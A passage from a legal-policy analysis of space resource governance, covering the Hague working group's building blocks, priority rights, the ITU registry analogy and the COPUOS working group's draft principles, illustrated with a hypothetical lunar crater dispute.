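The opposite claim, that custom forbids extraction, has much less support. Governments that object to mining have not asked the United States, Russia or China to give up their lunar samples, and a large share of the treaty's parties have now formally endorsed the contrary view.

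Practice so far gives even less support to any right beyond owning extracted material. No national law or clause in the Accords establishes that a company may reserve a crater, consume a whole asteroid or ignore the interests of countries that cannot reach the Moon. On ownership itself, a change in China's position would matter more than another dozen signatures to the Accords. If China sold lunar material, or passed a law letting its companies own what they mined, the most important remaining objection to a customary right of ownership would largely disappear.

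## The Hague working group's building blocks

In 2019 The Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group proposed twenty "building blocks" for a future framework, including an internationally recognised right to reserve sites such as lunar craters. One government cannot create such a right alone, because it is only useful if other countries recognise it.

### Who sat in the group

The group grew out of a round table in The Hague on 1 December 2014, according to the Netherlands' *The Hague Space Resources Governance Working Group* (2018), a factsheet for the UN. It began work in 2016 and held eight meetings in Leiden and Luxembourg. Leiden University's International Institute of Air and Space Law ran the secretariat, and seven organisations from Brazil, Indonesia, Japan, Luxembourg, South Africa and the United States were its partners.

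Only members took decisions. Observers could comment, but at meetings they spoke only when the chair invited them. By the end, the group had 32 members and more than 90 observers, according to its press release (SpaceWatch.Global, 2019). They came from governments, space agencies, companies, universities and campaign groups. The chair, René Lefeber, worked for the Dutch foreign ministry.

Companies that hoped to mine were well represented in the group. Acierno's *The Industry Perspective* lists seven that took part: three from the United States and one each from Japan, Britain, the Netherlands and Canada. Two of them, Deep Space Industries and ispace, also helped fund the group, along with Dutch ministries, a law firm, a university and two foundations.

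None of the host organisations was Russian, Chinese or Indian, and none of the seven companies came from a developing country. Experts from poorer countries did take part. In an interview for the Luxembourg Space Agency's *Building blocks of a future space economy*, Giuseppe Reibaldi, the executive secretary, said there were about 120 people from 34 countries. But their agreement did not commit their governments to anything.

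Christensen (2019), in *Civil Society Participation in Space Exploration Policy*, calls the group a "Track 1.5" process, diplomats' term for talks that mix officials with private experts. Christensen's employer, the Secure World Foundation, was one of the group's sponsors. The format helped members speak openly and finish in four years. It also meant that the result, unlike a COPUOS text, did not have the agreement of rival governments.

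The group left open whether its framework should be a treaty or soft law. Most of the blocks describe what "the international framework should" contain, so they are closer to requirements for future rules than to actual rules. The published commentary, Bittencourt Neto, Hofmann, Masson-Zwaan and colleagues' *Building Blocks for the Development of an International Framework* (2020), explains each block, its legal basis and the alternatives that members discussed. Because its editors had worked on the project, the commentary is more useful for understanding the group's intentions than for judging whether its choices were right.

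### Adaptive governance

The group's general approach was "adaptive governance", which means regulating step by step as technology and practice develop. Frosch had complained in 1980 about writing rules for activities that nobody had tried. Adaptive governance is a reasonable answer to that complaint because it would not set a production limit or a royalty for an industry that does not exist. The Netherlands took this approach at the UN in 2022, when it suggested that delegates focus on the search for resources and leave extraction for later.

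Deciding when the appropriate time has come is difficult. The phrase is about as vague as "about to become feasible" in the Moon Agreement, and the first operators will have a reason to argue that it is still too early. The Hague Space Resources Governance Working Group's drafting made this slightly harder. Its *Draft Building Blocks for the Development of an International Framework* (2017) made an international body responsible for reviewing the framework and for its "modification or amendment". The final text kept the review but dropped those words. Block 20 still calls for "further development" but doesn't make anyone responsible for it.

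### Priority rights and resource rights

The group's most important proposal, in Block 7, would let an operator obtain a priority right "to search for and/or recover space resources" for a maximum time and within a maximum area. The right would take effect when entered in an international registry, and other states would recognise it. The full text is in Luxembourg and the Netherlands' *Building blocks for the development of an international framework* (2024).

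According to Radi's *Space Mining in Practice*, the group wanted to protect a company's chance of recovering what it spends on finding and developing a deposit. It also wanted to keep competitors from interfering with each other. This was the protection from rival miners that Senator Schmitt had found missing in 1980. With a priority right, a company could rely on access to a deposit for a limited time without owning the ground.

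Block 7 sets no duration or area for the right, because both should depend on each project's circumstances. It also doesn't specify who grants the right. Under block 14 states register their operators' rights, and under block 18 an international body governs the registry, but neither block specifies whether that body may refuse an entry. If it may not, the registry does little more than publish national claims, whereas a body with that power would begin to resemble the International Seabed Authority, which industrial states accepted only after they had secured ways to block its decisions.

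It is also unclear how much a priority right excludes. Masson-Zwaan, Lefeber and colleagues (2018) report in *The Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group* that some people asked during the public consultation on the draft how a priority right differed from an exclusive right. The final text does not explain the difference. The most natural reading is that nobody else may prospect for or extract the registered resources during the period, but others may still cross the area.

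Block 8 says that the framework should ensure that operators can lawfully acquire resource rights over extracted material "through domestic legislation, bilateral agreements and/or multilateral agreements", and should enable states to recognise these rights mutually. The draft had not mentioned domestic legislation. By adding it, the group in effect endorsed the approach of the United States and Luxembourg, although the block also requires extraction to comply with Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. Someone who thinks Article II forbids owning extracted ice could therefore argue that the block contradicts itself.

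The group's definition of "space resources" matters for the lunar poles. It excludes satellite orbits and radio frequencies. It also excluded all solar energy at first, but the final version counts sunlight as a resource when an operator collects it "from unique and scarce locations". The bright ridges above polar craters are the obvious example, and an operator could apparently reserve one for a time.

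### What operators and their states would owe

The building blocks would require states to give due regard to the interests of "all countries and humankind", whereas Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty protects only the interests of the treaty's other parties. Before a project goes ahead, states would have to review whether it can run safely. They would also have to take "appropriate measures" to avoid or reduce harms including contamination, debris, interference with other missions, and damage to sites internationally recognized for their scientific or historical value. If harm occurs or seems likely, the responsible state would have to respond and consider whether to change or end the project.

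Block 11 would let states set up safety zones, as the Artemis Accords did a year later. A zone must not impede free access, but the state may restrict access for a limited period if it gives timely public notice and explains why. Radi points out that this power goes further than the Accords.

Under block 13, which covers benefit sharing, the framework "should not require compulsory monetary benefit-sharing". States would have to promote participation by all countries, particularly developing countries. The block suggests training, exchange of information, joint ventures, technology on mutually acceptable terms and an international fund. Companies "should be encouraged" to share benefits.

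The twenty building blocks do not use the phrase "common heritage of mankind", but the group clearly borrowed from Article 11 of the Moon Agreement. The blocks repeat the terms "orderly and safe" and "rational", and they include the needs of developing countries. Article 11 also gives special consideration to countries that helped to explore the Moon. Block 4 adapts this to credit mine operators instead of countries, taking particular account of "the contributions of pioneer operators".

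### The crater under the building blocks

Suppose states A and B have both joined a framework that follows the blocks closely. A licenses the company and reviews the mine's safety. It then records in the international registry that the company has a priority right to half the crater floor for fifteen years. A also announces the mine, and any safety zone, in a separate public database.

For those fifteen years B may not mine ice in the company's half of the crater, but it can use the other half if nobody has registered it. It is less clear whether B may take scientific cores from the company's half, because the definition of recovering a resource makes no exception for research. The framework is supposed to take particular account of the needs of science, so a sensible registry would write an exception into the entry. B would be safer if it had already had the crater listed as a scientific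 site, since A would then have to take measures to avoid damaging it.

A sets the safety zone itself. The zone may be no larger than safety and the prevention of interference require, but no outside body checks this in advance. B's rover may drive through unless A has closed the area. A could easily justify a week's closure for blasting. It could also announce one closure after another, and the building blocks set no limit on the total. If A's and B's zones overlap, the two states must consult.

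While the mine runs, A must make sure someone monitors its effects, and must respond if dust threatens B's instruments. When the company leaves, A must report the condition of the site, including any equipment left behind. A must also give other countries some help to take part in space mining, perhaps through places on a training course or access to survey data, but neither A nor the company has to pay them.

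If A and B disagree over any of this, block 19 encourages them to use consultation, arbitration or a court. It mentions the Permanent Court of Arbitration's 2011 rules for space disputes. Those rules are optional, so B can use them only if A agrees, whereas under the Moon Agreement B could turn to the UN Secretary-General without A's consent.

Radi imagines a different dispute, in which one company is the first to announce a mission to an area and another is the first to land there. Under block 7, neither announcing first nor landing first gives a company priority, because the right depends on registration. But the blocks have no rule for choosing between two companies that apply for the same area.

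### The comparison with satellite orbits

A registry of this kind already exists for satellites. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency with 193 member states that coordinates radio frequencies and the orbits that go with them. Mahulena Hofmann of the University of Luxembourg, who took part in the Hague group, thinks it a better model for space resources than the International Seabed Authority. Hofmann (2018), in *ITU Framework*, describes how a satellite operator gets protection:

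1. The operator applies to its national authority, which sends a description of the planned system to the ITU.
2. The ITU publishes the plan, so that other countries can object if it would interfere with their own systems.
3. The countries concerned try to settle the problem. If they fail, ITU staff can help, and an elected board of up to twelve people can decide.
4. ITU staff check the filing against the rules and record it in a master register. Other countries must then avoid harmful interference with it.
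5. If the operator has not started using the frequency within seven years of the first filing, the ITU can cancel the entry.

Most of these steps would transfer to mining. A would publish the company's plan, B would object, and a technical body would help them divide the crater before anyone landed. Since 2012 the ITU has also been able to cancel an entry if its holder causes serious interference and other remedies have failed. Hofmann suggests that a mining registry could have the same power. That would add a real penalty to the crater rules, which the building blocks lack.

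The seven-year rule exists because filing for an orbital position is much cheaper than launching a satellite. Countries and companies can reserve positions for satellites they may never build, which engineers call "paper satellites". A mining registry would attract the same behaviour, and it would probably be worse because there are so few good polar sites.

The building blocks set no deadline for starting work. The maximum period in block 7 would eventually end an idle claim, but a period long enough for a mine to recover its investment would also let an idle claim keep others out for years. If the company in the crater example ran out of money in its first year, B would have to wait another fourteen years. The blocks limit the area of each right but not the number of rights one operator may hold, so a company could register several craters and sell access to whichever turned out best. A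 deadline for landing equipment, and a later one for producing water, would solve much of this problem. The phrase "specific circumstances" leaves room for both, but the negotiators would have to add them.

The ITU has also tried reserving places for latecomers. In the 1970s, poorer countries began to fear that rich ones would fill the geostationary orbit before they could launch satellites of their own. A conference in 1988 therefore gave every country one orbital position, with frequencies for a national satellite, which it keeps even if it doesn't use them. Hofmann found that thirty years later only 28 national administrations had brought networks into use under that plan.

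The Hague group did not propose reserving sites for individual countries. The ITU's experience with reserved orbital positions gives that decision some support, because a reservation does little for a country that cannot afford a satellite, and a mine would cost more. There are also too few good craters to give one to each of 193 countries. But a country could lease out its reserved site or trade it for a share in someone else's project, so the low use of orbital positions does not show that reserving sites would be pointless.

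A more basic problem with the analogy, which Hofmann acknowledges, is that orbits and frequencies are renewable and minerals are not. A retired satellite's position can be fully reused by the next operator, but a company with a fifteen-year priority right may have taken all the ice by the time the right ends. The time limit is the group's main safeguard for latecomers, and it protects them only if the deposit outlasts the right. A limit on the tonnes, or on the share of a deposit, that one operator may take would suit ice better than a limit on years.

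Satellite operators also have a stronger motive to cooperate than miners do. Two satellites using the same frequency in the same place can ruin each other's signals, so both operators gain from coordination, whereas a miner who keeps a rival out of a crater gets more ice.

### What changed between 2017 and 2019

The group published its draft in September 2017, and collected comments on it until October 2018. The final text differs on several contested points.

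| Subject | 2017 draft | 2019 text |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for resources | Framework should allow "unrestricted search" | No such provision |
| Harmful interference | Operators shall not cause it | States consult if they have reason to expect it |
| Risk of harm | "Precautionary approach" to avoid it | "Appropriate measures" to avoid and reduce it |
| Response to harm | Once harm has occurred | Also when harm is reasonably expected |
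| Recognising others' resource rights | Framework should provide for it | Framework should enable it |
| Overlapping safety zones | No provision | States consult |
| Disputes | "Amicable resolution" | Courts, arbitration and other methods |

The changes on interference and precaution favour miners. The draft would have let B object to any harmful interference with its work, whereas the general principle in the final text is a duty to consult, which Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty already imposes. Block 10 still asks states to take appropriate measures against interference, but a state could do so and interference could still occur. Other changes help the miner's neighbours, because states would have to act before expected harm occurs and announce safety zones in advance.

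The draft had offered both "unrestricted search" and priority rights to search, which contradicted each other. The group kept the priority rights and dropped "unrestricted search". A company could therefore keep others from prospecting in a registered area, though a state that wanted to look for ice there could still cite its freedom of exploration under Article I.

The text on benefit sharing hardly changed, although the issue had divided the group more than any other. Hofmann told the Luxembourg Space Agency that the biggest tension was between colleagues from countries with different economic systems. Some wanted to require operators to pay part of their gains into an international fund, while others wanted contributions to be voluntary. The 2017 draft already ruled out compulsory payment, and the group kept that position after two more years of discussion.

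### Objections to the blocks

Radi describes priority rights as a "first come, first served" approach. This favours the few countries and companies that can already survey and reach the Moon. Radi considers it an open question whether anyone may limit the freedom of exploration and use in this way. Defenders of the blocks can point to the limits on time and area, meant to balance the pioneer's investment against everyone else's freedom. They can also argue that without a registry the first to arrive would get the best site anyway, with no end date and no public record.

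That is a good reply for the ground itself, but less so for a deposit that one company can use up. On the legal question, states could agree to respect each other's registrations, as they do with entries at the ITU, but they could not use that agreement to take away the rights of a state that stayed out. If China or the United States stayed out, a priority right would be worth little wherever that country wanted to mine.

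Another objection is that the duty to share is too weak to mean much. A mining state could probably satisfy block 13 with a scholarship programme, however much its companies earned. One reply is that training and joint ventures may help a country without a space industry more than a small payment would. Another is that there are no profits to divide yet. Both replies have some merit, but under adaptive governance the group could have left the question of payment open until there were profits. Instead, it ruled out compulsory payment in advance. That decision favours the miners, and it is the only case where the blocks settle an economic question early.

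The companies' role in the group makes this look worse. Hofmann was struck by how little conflict there was between operators and states, and said the operators were keen to work under rules. This is not very surprising, since these rules would protect their sites and spare them a levy. Their support suggests that investors could accept the blocks, whereas Ratiner never thought they could accept the Moon Agreement. In *The Hague Building Blocks*, Hofmann defends the text on much the same ground, as a realistic approach that takes operators' interests into account.

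Finally, the blocks are not binding. Reibaldi argued that governments should pass them as national legislation rather than wait for the UN, because "industry cannot wait that long". This would work for safety reviews, monitoring and public notice, which a state can impose on its own companies as licence conditions, but not for priority rights. A can forbid its own companies to mine in the registered half of the crater, but it has no power over B's companies, and no country can set up an international registry by passing a national law.

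### Luxembourg and the Netherlands take the blocks to the UN

Luxembourg and the Netherlands, the two governments that had done most for the group, became its advocates in COPUOS. They submitted the text to the Legal Subcommittee in March 2020 as *Building blocks for the development of an international framework* (2020) and followed it with the commentary in *Building Blocks for the Development of an International Framework* (2022).

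On 12 November 2024, exactly five years after the group adopted the blocks, the two states submitted all twenty again. By then the UN working group was preparing its own draft principles and had invited contributions. The states wrote that each block addresses an issue the UN should consider for any regime on space resources. They did not ask delegates to adopt the text as it stood, and they added no deadline for using a claim or limit on how much ice one operator may take.

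The idea of priority rights has also spread beyond these two governments. The Moon Village Association, a non-governmental organisation, has asked the UN working group to clarify "non-exclusionary forms of priority and property rights". It argues that states must settle access before they can settle how to share benefits. A non-exclusionary right would be easier to reconcile with free access to all areas of the Moon. But if it let B mine the same ice, the company's investors would face the same problem that Schmitt described in 1980.

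## The UN working group on space resource activities

Luxembourg and the Netherlands sent the building blocks to a UN working group that had already existed for three years. COPUOS agreed on its mandate in 2021 and opened it to every member of the committee. According to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the group's official page, it has five tasks:

- collect information about space resource activities;
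- study the existing law, particularly the Outer Space Treaty;
- assess whether a further framework, including new international instruments, would be useful;
- develop "a set of initial recommended principles";
- identify further work, which may include rules on resource activities and benefit sharing.

The United States supported creating the group in 2021, provided that members could agree on a "pragmatic" work plan. According to Opinio Juris' *Space Resource Discussions in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses* (2021), the United States acknowledged that the Outer Space Treaty contains no comprehensive regime for using space resources, but said it "sees neither a need nor a practical basis to create such a regime". The fourth task, developing initial recommended principles, suits that position because such principles are much less than a regime, though states that want more can cite the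 fifth task.

### Timetable and drafts

The work plan covers 2023 to 2027. Delegates were to collect information in 2023, hold an international conference in 2024 and discuss possible principles in 2025. The chair and vice-chair would prepare a draft in 2026, and the group would finish it in 2027. COPUOS would then have to accept the principles by consensus before the General Assembly considered adopting them, perhaps in a dedicated resolution.

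Experts chosen by COPUOS members met in Luxembourg in March 2024 and in Vienna in April. Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024) reported a wide range of opinion at the two meetings but described a "grand bargain" as still within reach. The Legal Subcommittee then failed to reach consensus on a substantive report of its 2024 session, and the working group's leaders had to adjust their schedule, according to a UNOOSA circular (2024). They still produced a first draft about a year before the work plan required it.

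| Date | Text |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2025 | First draft, prepared by the vice-chair |
| 5–16 May 2025 | Delegates' edits to the preamble and headings |
| 7 July 2025 | Updated draft, with the edits and new proposals from May |
| 15 October and 17 December 2025 | Two further updates |
| April 2026 | Several drafts during and shortly after the Legal Subcommittee's session |
| September 2026 | Consolidated draft |

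Eighteen states sent written contributions for the first draft, including China, Russia, Luxembourg, Mexico, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. UNOOSA's list of contributors has no African state, and Morocco was the only African country to respond in an earlier round of comments on the group's mandate. The United States is also absent from the list, although it made an initial submission in 2023. The mandate encourages developing countries to take part, but richer states have supplied most of the written proposals.

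The group held four formal and four informal meetings during the April 2026 session, and three more informal ones just before and after it. Delegates agreed to go through the preamble, definitions and principles in order, according to a United Nations transcript. In another transcript, the Czech Republic welcomed the group's progress and called COPUOS the "primary and most legitimate forum" for legal questions about space.

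The group's chair, Steven Freeland, co-wrote the 2010 defence of the Moon Agreement. He published the consolidated draft in connection with a meeting on 24 September, the first of six planned before the Legal Subcommittee's session in April 2027. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, writes that in this draft "earlier alternatives have been selected, combined or removed", and sees it as a guide to where agreement on wording is emerging. That reading is reasonable, but states can still reject the chair's choices.

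The September draft replaced some of the 2025 wording. The July 2025 draft, Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, is still more useful for understanding the disagreements because it shows competing versions side by side.

### The principles in the July 2025 draft

The July draft has two parts. Part 1 covers concepts on which the group seemed to have a common understanding "in general terms", along with new proposals by individual members that the group had not yet discussed in detail. Part 2 contains provisions on which there was no common understanding. Much of the wording in Part 1 is also in square brackets, so the division between the parts is not clear-cut.

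Part 1 has nine numbered principles:

| Principle | What states would do |
|---|---|
| 1. International law | Comply with the UN Charter, the Outer Space Treaty and other applicable UN treaties |
| 2. Freedom and non-appropriation | Allow all states to conduct resource activities, preserve free access and avoid national appropriation |
| 3. Peaceful purposes | Use the Moon and other celestial bodies only peacefully |
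| 4. Safety | Give priority to human life and health, and help people in danger |
| 5. Environment | Avoid harmful contamination, minimise debris and restore sites as far as practicable |
| 6. Science and cooperation | Give priority to scientific missions that serve all humankind, and to resource activities that support them |
| 7. Information | Report the nature, locations and results of their activities, and share relevant data |
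| 8. Consultation | Give due regard to other states, avoid intentional interference and consult on request |
| 9. Responsibility | Review, authorise and continuously supervise companies' projects |

Some of this restates the Outer Space Treaty, but three provisions go further. Principle 5 would have states restore mined areas "to their original condition" to the greatest extent practicable. A company could remove its equipment and perhaps fill in a pit, but it could not replace ice it had sold, so the practicability qualifier would have to allow large exceptions.

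Principle 6 gives science a priority that it does not have in the treaty. Ünüvar (2025), in *Does International Space Law Permit the Prioritisation of Scientific Resource Activities*, describes growing competition between research and commerce at the lunar south pole, where both scientists and miners want access to the ice. Delegates had not settled how strong this priority should be. The heading of Principle 6 lists "Prioritization", "Freedom" and "Involvement" of scientific research as alternatives, which would lead to quite different rules.

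The third addition, in Principle 8, would require states to consider countries that cannot conduct resource activities now "but may wish to do so in the future". A country with no space programme may struggle to show that it has interests that Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty protects. The new wording would make that country's future interest explicit but would not reserve any ice for it.

### What counts as a space resource

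The July draft defines space resources as including natural, "abiotic" materials that could be extracted or recovered. Minerals, water, ice and gases appear in brackets as examples. Another bracketed passage excludes "satellite orbits, radio spectrum, solar energy or other resources not of a physical nature".

The ITU already has rules for using orbits and frequencies in a rational and equitable way, which is a good reason to leave them out. The Secure World Foundation makes this point and agrees that they are not space resources for the group's purposes. The same reason does not apply to sunlight, because no agency allocates the sunlit ridges near the lunar poles. The Hague group had dealt with this by counting sunlight as a resource when an operator collects it from a scarce location.

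If the exclusion remains, a company that covers a sunlit ridge with solar panels to run a data centre or sell electricity would not be conducting a space resource activity. The principles on restoring sites and consulting neighbours would mostly not apply to it, though the Outer Space Treaty still would. Panels that power an ice mine might be covered indirectly, because the draft has an option to include "related activities" such as processing.

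Another bracketed word, "primary", would limit the principles to missions whose main purpose is to find, extract or use resources. A research station that melts some ice for drinking water would not be covered. This would save scientists some paperwork, but a state could describe a large ice plant as support for a research station, much as it could under the Moon Agreement.

### Whether to endorse extraction

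Clause 2(E), in Part 2, would state that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. The Artemis Accords use nearly the same wording. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that the clause was still in the draft of 15 October and that there was still no common understanding on it.

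Part 1 already comes close to the same conclusion. Principle 2 makes outer space "free for all States to conduct space resource activities", and the draft defines those activities to include extraction. The natural reading is that some extraction is lawful, although someone who thinks that all extraction violates Article II could reply that the same principle prohibits any resource activity that amounts to national appropriation.

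The clause would matter more as evidence of agreement than as a rule. Russia and China have not agreed to the interpretation in the Accords, and a COPUOS text adopted by consensus would supply their agreement. Opponents have proposed bracketed text for the preamble that describes space resources as "an integral part of outer space". If that is right, Article II arguably covers the resources as well as the places where they lie. Delegates could keep both sentences to satisfy everyone, but each side would then cite the one that supports its position.

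The July draft does not identify who proposed any of the disputed text. States' own statements and laws give some idea of where they stand:

- The United States, Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have national laws that depend on the reading in 2(E).
- Russia objected in 2020 to any attempt to "privatize" the Moon, without making clear whether this included extracted ice.
- Indonesia maintains that common heritage applies to space resources, so it has reason to resist a clause that endorses extraction and omits sharing.
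- The Dominican Republic told the Legal Subcommittee in 2025 that non-appropriation "must be upheld and respected" and should guide the debate on resources, according to the United Nations transcript.

The Dominican statement does not show whether the country opposes 2(E), because both sides in the debate endorse non-appropriation. The Dominican Republic had signed the Artemis Accords in October 2024, which suggests that it does not regard all extraction as a violation of that principle.

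China plans to use lunar resources itself, so it has little reason to want extraction declared illegal. But it also has reasons not to endorse a sentence taken almost word for word from an American-led text. Different wording might be easier for China to accept than a concession on the substance.

Supporters of 2(E) would lose less by dropping it than opponents would by accepting it. American and Luxembourg law will remain as they are without the clause, but a country that considers extraction illegal would contradict its own interpretation by joining a consensus that includes it. Leaving it out therefore looks like the easiest compromise, particularly since Part 1 already allows resource activities.

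### Safety zones and consultation

Clause 4(C) would let states establish a "temporary" safety zone around a resource site where necessary to assure safety and avoid harmful interference. Delegates had not agreed whether to call it a safety zone or a coordination zone, whether states would "establish" or "declare" it, or whether they must notify all other states in advance.

Declaring a "coordination zone" sounds like asking others to make contact before they arrive, while declaring a "safety zone" sounds more like closing the area. Neither version of the clause obliges other states to respect the zone, though the Accords include such a commitment for signatories only. The clause also sets no maximum size or duration.

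The United States supports safety zones through the Accords, and Luxembourg through the building blocks. Russia would find it hard to oppose all safety zones, because its own law allows rules for an area around a Russian space object. It could still oppose a multilateral text that made American zones look more legitimate. Dropping 4(C) would not prevent Accords signatories from announcing zones, so opponents might do better to accept the clause in exchange for limits on the zones' size and duration.

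The dispute over prior consultation is harder to understand. Under Part 1, a state that fears interference from another's plans may request consultations, and the other state must consult in good faith. Part 2 would also require the state planning the activity to consult, before proceeding, any state it has reason to believe may suffer interference.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty already contains much the same duty, though the disputed clause is somewhat broader because it covers all states and interference that "may" occur. Without the clause, the principles would spell out only the neighbour's right to ask. The treaty duty would still apply, because Principle 1 requires compliance with the treaty, but a company or new licensing office that read only the principles could miss it.

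Advance notice raises a similar problem. Part 1 would have states report on their activities when "conducting" them, which repeats the weakness of Article XI. The alternative in Part 2 would have them report before they start and describe any measures to prevent interference, and possibly the results of an environmental assessment. This would be more useful to neighbours, who need to know about a planned mine before they can request consultations about it.

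### Using up a deposit or a celestial body

Clause 5(A)(h) would have states avoid the "depletion of space resources located at an area" of the Moon or another celestial body, and avoid destroying a body that contains resources. Neither Article II nor the building blocks set a clear limit of this kind.

The two halves of the clause would have very different effects. Mines normally deplete the deposits they work, so a strict ban on depletion would stop much ordinary mining. How much it would stop depends on the size of the "area", which the draft does not specify. The company in the crater example could not finish extracting the ice if the area is the pit, but it could empty the whole crater without breaching the ban if the area is the entire south polar region.

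The ban on destruction is clearer and would interfere much less with the mines companies plan to build on the Moon. It would prevent an operator from dismantling a planet for materials, and it would partly clarify the boundary between extraction and appropriation. Its main problem is that mining a small asteroid might require consuming it whole.

Delegates could separate the clause's two halves, exempt asteroids below a certain size, and replace the ban on depletion with a limit on the share of a deposit that one operator may take. The July text includes none of these changes, so states that plan to mine have a good reason to oppose the clause as drafted, even if they do not want to destroy anything larger than a boulder.

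### Benefit sharing

The preamble repeats the principle in Article I of the Outer Space Treaty that space activities should benefit all countries and be "the province of all humankind". The July draft contains no agreed rule on what a state that mines space resources would owe others. Under a proposal in Part 2, members revising the principles would only have to consider developing rules for "equitable sharing" of benefits, and members had not reached a common understanding on this proposal either.

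One member had proposed a separate principle on international cooperation, under which states should promote training, technology transfer and joint ventures, and explore mechanisms under UN auspices for sharing benefits equitably. Most of this resembles the Hague group's block on benefit sharing. The proposal differs mainly in leaving the form of sharing open, whereas the Hague text ruled out compulsory payments. Luxembourg, a sponsor of the building blocks, could probably accept the training and joint ventures more easily than a new UN mechanism.

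China has sided with the G77 on benefit sharing, but its interests may diverge from Indonesia's once mining begins, because China would be one of the states expected to share. General language about developing countries' needs would cost China less than a fund that took a percentage of its production.

The phrase "province of all humankind" may be acceptable to everyone because it does not settle this. On 3 November 2026, President Trump proclaimed that space beyond Earth is "the province of all humans" and is open to development, use and permanent settlement by Americans. Cowing (2026) reproduces the proclamation in *Presidential Outer Space Proclamation* and asks what it adds to existing treaties.

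Smith (2026) notes in *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"* that the proclamation provides no direction or funding. Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council in Trump's first term, told Smith that the phrase does not make space a global commons in a legal sense and that this has been the American view under several administrations.

Under Pace's interpretation, the United States could join a consensus on the preamble without accepting a duty to share proceeds. Developing countries could join the same consensus and later cite the wording as a basis for sharing. Delegates made a similar bargain over "common heritage" in 1979, but it failed when it met opposition in the US Senate. This time there is no treaty to ratify, so the ambiguity would carry less risk for the United States but would also be less useful to developing countries.

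### An international supervisory body

Another member had proposed a principle called "Control". Its third paragraph provides that states "will consider establishing a special international body" to ensure compliance with the law on resource activities, for the benefit of all states. The group had not discussed this in detail by July 2025.

Part 2 contains a related list of functions that an "international mechanism, including appropriate procedures" might one day have:

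- license, monitor or coordinate resource activities;
- manage resources rationally;
- register equipment and structures;
- coordinate requests for consultations;
- settle disputes peacefully.

The phrase "including appropriate procedures" comes from the Moon Agreement's commitment to establish an international regime, and "rational management" is one of that regime's purposes. American officials are likely to notice the resemblance to the agreement, and the United States would probably resist a body with power to grant or refuse licences.

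Supporters have a reasonable case for at least some of these functions. Without a register, two states may not learn that they want the same crater until their landers arrive. An office that published plans and passed on requests for consultation would partly address this problem without controlling who may mine. But the draft lists that office alongside a licensing authority, so a state that fears licensing may refuse to discuss the office.

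The proposal also commits states to very little. They "will consider" a body, with no deadline for doing so, which is weaker than the Moon Agreement's undertaking to establish a regime.

### Legal force and revision

The preamble to the July draft includes a bracketed statement that the principles "do not create any legally binding rights or obligations" and are not meant to affect states' existing ones. One member's alternative text is equally clear that they are not binding, and would have states apply them voluntarily through national mechanisms. The brackets probably reflect disagreement over the wording, since a mandate to write recommended principles already implies that they will not be binding.

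Most of the draft nevertheless uses "shall", the usual word for an obligation in a treaty. This makes sense where a principle repeats the Outer Space Treaty, because the duty is already binding. It is misleading for new provisions, such as restoring a mined site. A state that failed to restore a site would depart from a recommendation, but that alone would not violate international law. The delegates were aware of the problem, since they left "shall" and "should" as alternatives in the last line of the preamble.

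The statement on legal force could also weaken 2(E). If the principles do not affect existing rights and obligations, a government could accept the sentence on extraction and later argue that it had never changed its interpretation of Article II. The United States could still cite the consensus as evidence of how states interpret the treaty, but opponents could cite the statement on legal force in reply.

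Supporters of soft law argue that consensus is valuable in itself. Open Lunar's *Inside COPUOS*, an interview with the Pakistani delegate Hasan Abbas, presents consensus as a source of durable outcomes. Ünüvar thinks the principles may well become the foundations of international law on space resources. Whether they do depends mostly on what governments write into their licences.

Under the review clause, states "may" review the principles through COPUOS as resource activities evolve, and revise them if circumstances warrant. The clause sets no date or event that would start a review, and one state could block any change. The Moon Agreement is stronger on this point because its review conference does not need every party's consent.

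A longer version in Part 2 lists 15 subjects for later work, including benefit sharing, ownership rights, liability for damage, safety zones and separate rules for different types of celestial body. These are most of the hard questions about space mining, which suggests that the delegates expected to leave much unfinished in 2027. An alternative proposal includes "regular reviews" and would let any member submit changes. This would make it easier to put a question on the agenda, but it would not make it easier for members to agree on an answer.

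### The crater under the draft

If COPUOS adopted Part 1 of the July text without any of the disputed additions, A would have to set up a process for reviewing mining projects before it could license the company, and then supervise the mine throughout its life. These instructions are fairly clear for a licensing office and more detailed than Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty.

A would have to give priority to scientific missions that promote the interests of all humankind, so it should at least consider delaying the mine until B has drilled its cores of undisturbed ice. B's plan to supply a base has a weaker claim to priority, unless the base itself supports research of that kind. The draft does not specify how long a scientific mission may delay a commercial one, and A's officials would make the first decision.

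B might not hear about the mine until it was under way. If it did hear in time, it could request consultations, and A would have to take part in good faith, but the principles would not require A to wait for agreement. Both states would have to refrain from intentional actions that may cause harmful interference, but dust from routine digging is a side effect, so A could deny that the interference was intentional.

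The company would have no priority right, because the July draft provides for neither priority rights nor a registry to record them. B's rover could enter the crater, and a rival miner could set up nearby as long as it did not intentionally interfere.

If the Part 2 clauses were added, A would have to notify the UN and consult B before the mine opened. A could declare a temporary zone around the pit, and it would have to stop the company from depleting the "area", a term whose meaning is unsettled. The company could not unduly interfere with B's scientific work, but this rule protects only "existing" activities. If B had already started drilling, the company would have to work around it, but B could not rely on the clause if the mine came first.

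Clause 2(E) would help A answer the charge that its company was appropriating the Moon. It would not make the company the owner of the ice in its tank, because stating what is not appropriation does not create property rights. For those, the company would still depend on A's national law and on other countries' willingness to recognise it. A country with no space programme could cite the promise of benefits for all humankind, but neither part of the draft entitles it to a payment or to any of the ice.

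## What would make a space resource regime binding

Lawyers call a rule binding when someone has a legal duty to follow it. A government or company deciding whether to respect a rule on lunar ice will also care about more practical matters, so it helps to separate four things that "binding" can mean:

- a legal duty exists;
- the duty covers the actor in question;
- others would notice a breach;
- a breach would cost the actor something.

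A rule can have some of these properties without the others. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, scattering thousands of fragments across a busy orbit. China was a party to the Outer Space Treaty, and Article IX arguably required it to consult other states first. China did not do so, and other countries soon detected the debris. Several governments protested, but none pursued a formal claim. The duty arguably existed, applied to China and was easy to check, but China faced few consequences for ignoring it.

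### Consent and outsiders

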